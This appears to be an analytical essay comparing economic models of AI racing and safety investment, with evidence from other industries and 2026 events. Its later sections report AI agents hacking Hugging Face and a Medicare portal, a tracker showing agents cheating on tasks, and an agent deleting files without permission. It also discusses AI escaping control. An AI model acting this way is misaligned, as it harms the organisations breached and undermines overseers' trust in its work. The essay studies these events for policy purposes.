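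Accelerationists object to income support on moral as well as economic grounds. In his manifesto, Andreessen compares people who receive a universal basic income to "zoo animals" that the state farms. He thinks people need to be useful and proud of their work. Accelerationists also worry that the taxes needed to fund income support would slow the growth they believe makes everyone richer.

There is some evidence that people work less when they get free money. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the others, and their labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower. That is a drawback, but it is far from mass idleness. The trial can't show what a permanent income would do, or how people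 would live if no employer wanted them.

The objection also depends on useful work being available. If it is, modest support will be enough and most people will keep their jobs. If AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply, withholding support will not make people useful. Rich people who live on dividends do not usually seem farmed, which suggests that the problem is dependence on someone who can stop the payments. Accelerationists therefore have a good reason to prefer capital accounts to a benefit that the government can cut in any year.

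### Would central control share them better?

A government could pay the profits of a public AI developer to everyone, including people who never use AI, even if that developer had competitors.

In the earlier example, AI costs $1 a unit to supply and a monopolist charges $10.50. If customers buy another million units for each dollar the price falls below $20, perfect competition would give users a surplus of $181 million. A profit-maximising public monopoly would give them $45 million and pay the public $90 million in dividends, so $45 million of the possible benefit would be lost. If the government instead kept the competitive market and taxed each unit at $2, it would raise $34 million for everyone and cost users $36 million, a net loss of only $2 million. A public monopoly could choose the same $3 price, but it would have no rival to force its costs down.

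Licensing alone could concentrate the gains. If officials allow only three developers and prices rise, the extra profit goes to those companies' owners unless the government taxes it.

Central control also leaves open who controls the money. Norway and Equatorial Guinea both got rich from oil, and in both the state took a large share. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, saved much of its income for all its citizens. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew extremely wealthy while many of the country's people stayed poor. A government that no longer needed its citizens as workers or taxpayers would have less reason to treat them well, whether it owned the AI or only taxed it.

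An international project has a better claim to spreading the benefits among countries, because no world government exists to tax developers on behalf of poor ones. MAGIC, a proposed global monopoly on advanced AI, was meant to have its members share the benefits. But the United States and China would have to agree to give away income they could otherwise keep, and a project led by the United States alone would not be obliged to share anything.

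Central control could help workers most by limiting how fast AI displaces them. Suppose AI displaces 10 million people, and the economy can find new jobs for 2 million of them a year. If the displacement takes two years, 6 million people are still out of work when it ends. If a cap on development spreads it over five years, hardly anyone waits long for a new job. The cap would also delay cheaper products and new medicines for everyone, and it would do little for workers if the jobs AI created came only after AI had spread.

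## What economic models say about competition and safety

Longtermists want to slow AI down mostly because they think racing makes developers careless. Researchers have been building mathematical models of this effect since 2013. Most of the models support the longtermists' view, but in one, competition makes businesses invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. The results differ mainly because of the models' assumptions about who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

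### The original race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* developers racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a developer down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much a developer minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

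Suppose no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a developer's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if this developer wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

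or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50% with two developers and 80% with five. A developer in a larger field is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two developers and 60% with five.

The race becomes more dangerous when developers know their own capability. With two developers, the risk in this example rises from 50% to 67%, because a weak developer knows it must cut corners to win. In this version, adding developers can occasionally reduce the risk. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting (*μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5), going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak developer taking chances.

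The least realistic assumption is that developers choose their precautions once and the first success ends the contest. Real developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue years after ChatGPT came out. Developers have less reason to take safety risks to finish first if second place is still profitable.

### How much delay a racing developer accepts

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) instead models how fast developers choose to advance. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so developers choose only how much computing power to give capability research.

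Some of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. If developers delay, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to danger at that level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future profits of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a large commercial prize and the rest keep an ordinary business.

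Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A racing developer accepts the delay only if this value is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where

- *N* is the number of developers;
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later;
- *κ* is how much a head start helps, with each month ahead multiplying a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^*κ*;
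- *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain between them.

The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by slowing down alone. The developer removes only 1/*N* of the hazard that all *N* would remove together, but it bears the full loss from its own delay, which is *r* for the later payoff plus *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* for the reduced chance of the prize. Multiplying that loss by *N* gives the hurdle.

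Gan's main example has three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, no developer falls behind by waiting and the developers take the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as a developer under the common rule.

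| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

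The unlimited common rule nearly halts capability research. Governments seem more likely to adopt the version with a 12-month limit, but it leaves much more of the risk in place.

The hurdle rises from 5% a month with two developers to 10.6% with four, because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the hazard. Gan assumes that an extra developer adds no danger of its own. If each one does add danger, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises with every developer added, up to the five Gan tested.

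Restraint by a single developer reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve.

Full openness does much better, lowering the hurdle to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all the hazard its own research added. This is an unexpected argument for openness, which accelerationists usually favour for speed. But an open-weight release often shares a finished model without the research behind it. Gan notes that delays in publishing, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the effect. The only catastrophe in the model is AI escaping human control,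 so the calculation leaves out criminals who might use what developers publish.

Audits without speed limits have a smaller effect. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race, because developers would respond to better safety by going faster. If audits led all of them to raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also raise research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would be 4% with the same safety share under a common rule.

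Gan is right that audits leave the incentive to race in place, but a 21-point fall is still large. It is more than one developer achieves by almost stopping its research, and three-quarters of the fall from a 12-month delay shared by all developers. A bigger doubt is whether audits would make anyone spend five times as much on safety.

### What the 75% rests on

The 75% risk is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows how much each arrangement would change a risk of that size, but it gives no evidence that the risk is that large.

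Gan also tries a risk of 25%. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. Surveys of AI researchers report lower median risks, of 5–10%. A month's delay from the racing pace would reduce the hazard by 0.63% if the risk is 10%, and by 0.31% if it is 5%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify the delay, so the rule would slow developers a little at 5% and not at all below about 4%. An accelerationist could therefore accept the model and still oppose the rule because they think the risk is too small.

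The model's weakest part is *κ*, because nobody measured it. Gan picked the value at which three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and therefore assumed that commercial rivalry is strong enough to drive a fast race. With *κ* at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving *κ* lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

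The assumption that developers devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety also matters. Developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move the computing power they use to serve customers into safety research. Real developers value their customers, but they can devote more than 5% to safety.

Gan separates the effect of the prize from that of the externality. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If each developer instead had to account for all the hazard from its own research, as perfect liability might require, the risk would fall to 33%. This gives some support to people who prefer liability to licensing, although real liability would be imperfect.

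Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so it leaves out what users lose from delay and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. The rule delays the end of takeoff by 51 months, during which about 3.2% of people alive now would die. Even if AI could have saved them all, cutting the risk of extinction by 69 percentage points would easily justify the delay, but removing a 3% risk would justify it only if future generations count too.

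### When developers can watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the developers' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the leading developer's AI gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster could end both developers' profits. A developer's profits rise at rate *α* with its own progress and fall at rate *β* with its rival's.

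What the developers do depends on the hazard from racing, compared with two thresholds:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a developer's profits at a rate of 60% and a year of its rival's work lowers them at a rate of 40%. If safety advances half as fast as the developers can, the thresholds for the hazard are 10% and 30% a year. Below 10%, the developers cannot keep to a safe pace permanently, because either would earn more by racing whatever the other did. Between 10% and 30%, either restraint or racing can last, since each developer does best by matching the other. Above 30%, a developer would slow down at least briefly even if its rival never did, so racing cannot be permanent.

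These thresholds are high because the developers count only their own lost profits. In this example, the companies would race despite a 5% annual risk of catastrophe, which would horrify most people. Faster safety research lowers the thresholds considerably because developers lose less profit by waiting for it. If safety advanced 90% as fast as the developers could, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 6%, and a 5% annual risk would be enough to make restraint possible. Accelerationists could support public funding for safety research without accepting any limit on speed.

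Secrecy makes restraint harder because a developer that races in private builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the example with thresholds of 10% and 30%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that if the hazard is 12% a year, restraint lasts only if the developers learn of each other's progress within about six months. With a 15% hazard, they have about 15 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator such as METR follow progress inside each company.

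Transparency has more complicated effects in a companion model, where stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two rational developers that see each other's decisions immediately will both stop at a definite point. If another year's work would raise a developer's profits by 20% while its rival stood still, neither continues once the hazard exceeds 20% a year. Competing developers take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not much further in several of the paper's examples.

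If each developer learns too slowly that the other has stopped, however, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each has too little trust that its rival is rational. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can make things worse at first, because each developer is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases risk, but in most of these models it reduces it. Developers that choose only once can use information only to decide how much to cut corners on safety, while those that keep making decisions can also use it to reward a rival's restraint. The second case is closer to the real industry, so the argument for opening developers to outside evaluators is stronger than the argument for keeping their progress secret.

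Fudenberg and Koh assume in both of their models that the developers agree on how dangerous their work is, which is doubtful. If one developer puts the hazard at 1% and the other at 20%, the first will race no matter how well they can observe each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the developers do. But if safety researchers need frontier models to study, slowing development would slow their work too.

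### Racing at an expected loss

Some heads of AI companies warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) explain how such warnings could be sincere. In their model, developers divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a critical size, they keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave it worse off.

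Competition can lead two developers to race to build AGI even when both would be better off if neither did. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever builds AGI first. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2, so a developer with no rivals would not try. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −0.6 × 10, or −6, so the developer would rather win the race than lose it.

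A common rule would help developers in this position, so they could support one without seeking regulatory capture, although Sacks could still be right about Anthropic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same resources among more developers shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe is more likely when it does. This result supports having fewer developers, but it depends on total resources being fixed. New developers often bring their own money and chips, as xAI did.

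The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which limits on computing power can backfire. Giving developers more resources may make AI safer, particularly when there are few developers, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. A public project that put safety first could also lead private developers to be more careful.

They are more hopeful than Gan about one developer acting alone. If it can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a little restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business. Otherwise they speed up or do not respond. With four developers, the prize must be worth more than eight times a developer's ordinary business. A voluntary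 pause is therefore more likely to work in a market with two leaders than in a crowded one.

### When competition pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday errors and reaches a nearly opposite result. In its setup, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs but sometimes gives customers bad advice, for example about cancelling a booking, which leads to fines or damages the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce these errors by collecting more data for safety training.

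An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. That is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Competing agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. In Tsoy's model, an agency's profit responds to a change in its own costs more strongly than the industry's profit does, by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

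where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* is how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. With three agencies and *γ* at 0.8, the factor is 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the rate of avoidable errors, each agency's chatbot ends up with about 53% more data than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies, it has 91% more.

More competition does not always make the chatbots safer. Five agencies earn less each than three, so each has less to gain from cutting costs. Unless the developer makes up the difference, each chatbot in this example has 13% less safety data with five agencies than with three. The amount of safety data that would maximise industry profit falls even faster as the number of agencies rises.

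The developer may invest too little in safety because its safety work improves every agency's chatbot, but it keeps only part of the gain after bargaining over fees. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, as developers usually do. Adding competing developers lowers the fees but barely changes safety investment.

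In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes on the cost. Adding new liability increases investment if safety training can prevent most of the errors. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

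These results depend on businesses paying for the mistakes of the AI models they use. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes and assumes that AI changes costs too little to drive any business out of the market.

Safety can also affect who enters the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market in which established developers need very safe models to protect their reputations, while newcomers can release less safe ones. Where safety and performance conflict, a stricter safety limit reduces performance, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a model trained only for performance would have a safety error of 100. An established developer that must keep its safety error below 4 would have a performance error of at least 64, while a newcomer allowed a safety error of 25 could reduce its performance error to 25.

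A newcomer can therefore compete with much less data. This helps keep the market open, but partly by letting less safe models win customers. It also complicates laws that exempt small developers, because an exemption adds to an advantage they may already have. Equal standards would remove that advantage but make entry harder.

### Why the models disagree

In both Gan's and Tsoy's models, competition makes companies put more into whatever wins business from their rivals. Gan's developers win by being early, so they put too much into speed. Tsoy's agencies win customers by making fewer costly errors, so they put more into safety than is best for the industry as a whole.

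Competition rewards developers for safety that buyers can see and will pay for, but not for preventing harm to outsiders. A bank will avoid a model that gives its customers wrong balances. It has much less reason to avoid one that would help a stranger make a virus, or one that might escape from its developer's computers before release. A developer could easily do more than enough to prevent wrong balances and far too little about the other two problems.

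This weakens a common accelerationist argument. If each generation of models follows instructions more reliably, markets are probably rewarding reliability, as Tsoy would expect. But we can infer little from this about the risks in Gan's model, which customers don't pay to reduce. Longtermists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that competition undermines every kind of safety.

The two kinds of safety overlap, however. In race models, precautions usually slow a developer down, an effect that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the "alignment tax". But a programming agent that deletes files without permission is both a bad product and a small example of AI acting outside human control. Developers will work on that problem for commercial reasons. Customers put much less pressure on them to fix a model that behaves badly only in rare situations.

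### What to measure

The value of a head start is probably the easiest quantity to estimate. Researchers could take developers that were first to offer an important ability and check how many of the customers they gained from it were still with them a year later. Frontier models lose market share quickly on OpenRouter, which suggests that leads are worth less than Gan assumes, although leads may last longer where switching is harder or once AI does more of the research.

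Measuring how much a month of delay improves safety is harder. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development. Developers could give testers several extra months with a finished model and publish the number of serious faults found and fixed each month. If nearly all the faults turned up in the first few weeks, a short pause would capture most of the benefit, but if testers kept finding them at a steady rate, that would support a longer pause.

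The important number in Fudenberg and Koh's models is how long a developer can keep a new ability secret from its rivals. Outside evaluators could measure this by recording when each ability first appeared inside a company and when competitors learned of it. Developers could respond to each other in time if the gap is usually a few weeks, but a promise to slow down would be much harder to trust if it is a year.

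Investigators could use incident records to divide the losses from each incident among the developer, its customers and outsiders, then check whether the developer lost business afterwards. If customers were as likely to leave after a model harmed outsiders as after it harmed them, competition would be protecting outsiders too. If they left only when they were harmed themselves, that would support a common rule or liability for harm to outsiders. Near misses would need separate study, because incident records can't show the losses from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

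## What competition has done to safety in practice

Nobody can compare today's AI industry with one that has a single developer. All the leading developers face roughly the same rivals, so there is no protected company whose safety record could serve as a control. Comparing different years doesn't work well either. When OpenAI dominated the market in 2023, its models did not hack other companies, but they also lacked the ability to do so. Since then, the number of rivals has grown, models have become far more capable, and outsiders have looked harder for faults. Any of these changes could have increased the number of known incidents.

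The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from other industries, a laboratory game, developers' behavior under pressure, and their attempts to restrain themselves.

### Car inspections and hospitals

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations had to compete in other ways. Most drivers just want to pass. A station that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year, and owners were 11% less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

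Each additional testing station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, one more rival meant that stations passed roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Competition was probably the cause, since stations that tested only fleet vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Rivals also made little difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations. Competition increased leniency most at new stations.

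Each rival's effect is small compared with the cheating that happens anyway. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to fake, so a test that is harder to fake could reduce the harm without cutting the number of stations.

Competition seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service (NHS) began offering patients a choice of at least five hospitals, while paying hospitals a fixed price for each diagnosis. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, used the reform to compare hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few. Survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest, with no detectable increase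 in spending, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital. The hospitals probably became better run in general while trying to attract other patients. This is encouraging for accelerationists, because it suggests competing on what customers can see may also improve safety they can't see.

But the same reform made some care worse. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. This is probably because hospitals lost more money on these operations at the fixed price, so they had little reason to attract more patients for them.

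An earlier NHS market, in the 1990s, also had poor results. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green) and *Competition and Quality* (Burgess, Gossage and Propper) linked greater competition to more deaths after heart attacks. Hospitals' death rates were not public until 1999, so a hospital that saved money at the expense of safety was unlikely to lose business.

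Accelerationists can also point to *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), which found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but the effect was significant only if they faced competition. That makes sense, since customers who disapprove of a monopolist have nowhere else to go. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small companies can avoid misconduct if companies respond to new rivals by specialising. This result is probably of little relevance to frontier developers, which are few and large and mostly sell general-purpose models.

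The two industries differ mainly in who is harmed. A lenient inspection benefits the driver while strangers breathe the fumes, but in a bad hospital the patients themselves die. AI customers can be in either position, and competition is likely to supply leniency where they want it. A business wants accurate answers, but it may also prefer an agent that gets around obstacles to one that keeps stopping to ask permission. A lonely teenager may prefer a chatbot that never ends the conversation.

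### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people act as companies developing a technology. Each participant faced one opponent and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved them forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

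The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but participants did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. The winner then risked losing all their points from the game. That risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Even the harshest version of the game, with a maximum risk of 90%, strongly rewarded a little unsafe play. If the game lasts nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race and can expect about 99 points, after accounting for a 10% chance of losing everything.

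Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally liked taking risks would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Their other findings are more tentative because they come from patterns the researchers looked for afterward.

The clearest pattern was that participants copied each other. When a participant was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

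Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

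Longtermists can point out that many participants chose Unsafe even when they could lose their winnings by doing so. Developers have even less reason to be careful, because they also put outsiders at risk. Accelerationists can reply that participants copied Safe choices too, so restraint might spread without a regulator if developers can see each other's restraint.

But every participant had exactly one rival. Without a comparison group that played alone or against several opponents, the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less safe. It is better evidence of how people respond to each other once they are racing.

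### Warnings inside OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no protections. Months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

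OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

This is some of the most direct evidence that racing has made a developer less careful, but it isn't conclusive, because a monopolist would have release dates too. The earliest warnings came when OpenAI had much less competition for customers, which suggests that ordinary carelessness at a fast-growing company was part of the problem.

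*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it took every safety concern seriously, had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster. The company also halted the release of GPT-6.1. *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a "security sprint" with outside researchers that OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI acted after the attacks, when it could have acted on the earlier warnings, and it released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. An accelerationist could still see its response as a company correcting its mistakes without a new law.

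By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

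Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins by their models too. The number of published cases is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### Do buyers reward safer models?

OpenAI's customers do not seem to have punished it much for the Hugging Face attack. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% that quarter, helped by new models and price cuts. It might have grown even faster without the attack, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

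Investors were not put off either. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It then raised a record sum. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

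Buyers can now compare some aspects of safety directly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table shows the tracker's results alongside each developer's share of business spending on API access, from Menlo Ventures' September survey.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Developer's share of business spending |
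| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | At most 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 9% |

The two developers whose models cheated least receive 86% of the spending, which fits the accelerationist view that markets reward reliability. But they also make the most capable models, and Menlo surveyed businesses before some of the models in the table came out. Anthropic outsells OpenAI even though Anthropic's model cheated about five times as often.

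The cheating rates also vary too much for competition alone to explain them. All four developers compete with one another, yet Google makes both a model that cheats in 8% of runs and one that cheats in 63%. A developer's own choices evidently matter a great deal. OpenAI did well on this measure but has disclosed many serious incidents, so one measure can't serve as a general safety score.

To make misuse harder, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model still led the open-weight field in early December, so giving up some capability does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's position.

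This is a good example for accelerationists, because Moonshot made its product safer for outsiders while in a very competitive market. But the previous model scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

### How Character.AI faced its lawsuits

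Character.AI let people talk to AI companions, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. A 14-year-old user in Florida killed himself in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, 21 months after the death. In January 2026, the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with several families.

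Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its former valuation. The sale still needs court approval. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts and data to the buyer, but that the service will continue.

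An accelerationist could fairly say that existing law worked here. Families sued, the company changed its product, and adults will keep a service they like. No regulator had to decide in advance how a chatbot should talk to teenagers. But the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since the company also lost its younger users and faced much larger competitors.

Critics would answer that legal action came only after children had died and much of the money had been paid out. In August 2024, two months before the Florida lawsuit, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which bought out the company's investors. People who expect to be paid before anyone sues have less reason to worry about lawsuits. Bankruptcy also limits what later plaintiffs can recover.

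Liability may put more pressure on OpenAI, which has far more to lose. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, expects the ignored warnings to be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues over its agents, and predicts high punitive damages (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). That risk gives executives a reason to act on warnings, but also to discourage employees from putting them in writing.

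### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
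- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

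Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In this view, rivals agreed on common precautions within months of the first serious incidents, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. The precautions could also have helped at OpenAI, because a board committee that heard from independent auditors might have learned of the two employees' concerns. But Reuters reports that staff had taken earlier security concerns to the board, so informing the board may not be enough.

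Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". The accord does not set how long testing must take or require a company to delay a model that fails, and no Chinese developer signed it. As Gan's model suggests, developers might even respond to better safety by going faster.

Developers that choose their own outside auditors may favour lenient ones, as they might with private regulators. The New York garages became more lenient even though the state could take away their licences, whereas the accord gives no authority that power over AI auditors. Developers might still choose a strict auditor to impress customers, but only if customers can tell which auditors are strict.

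### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

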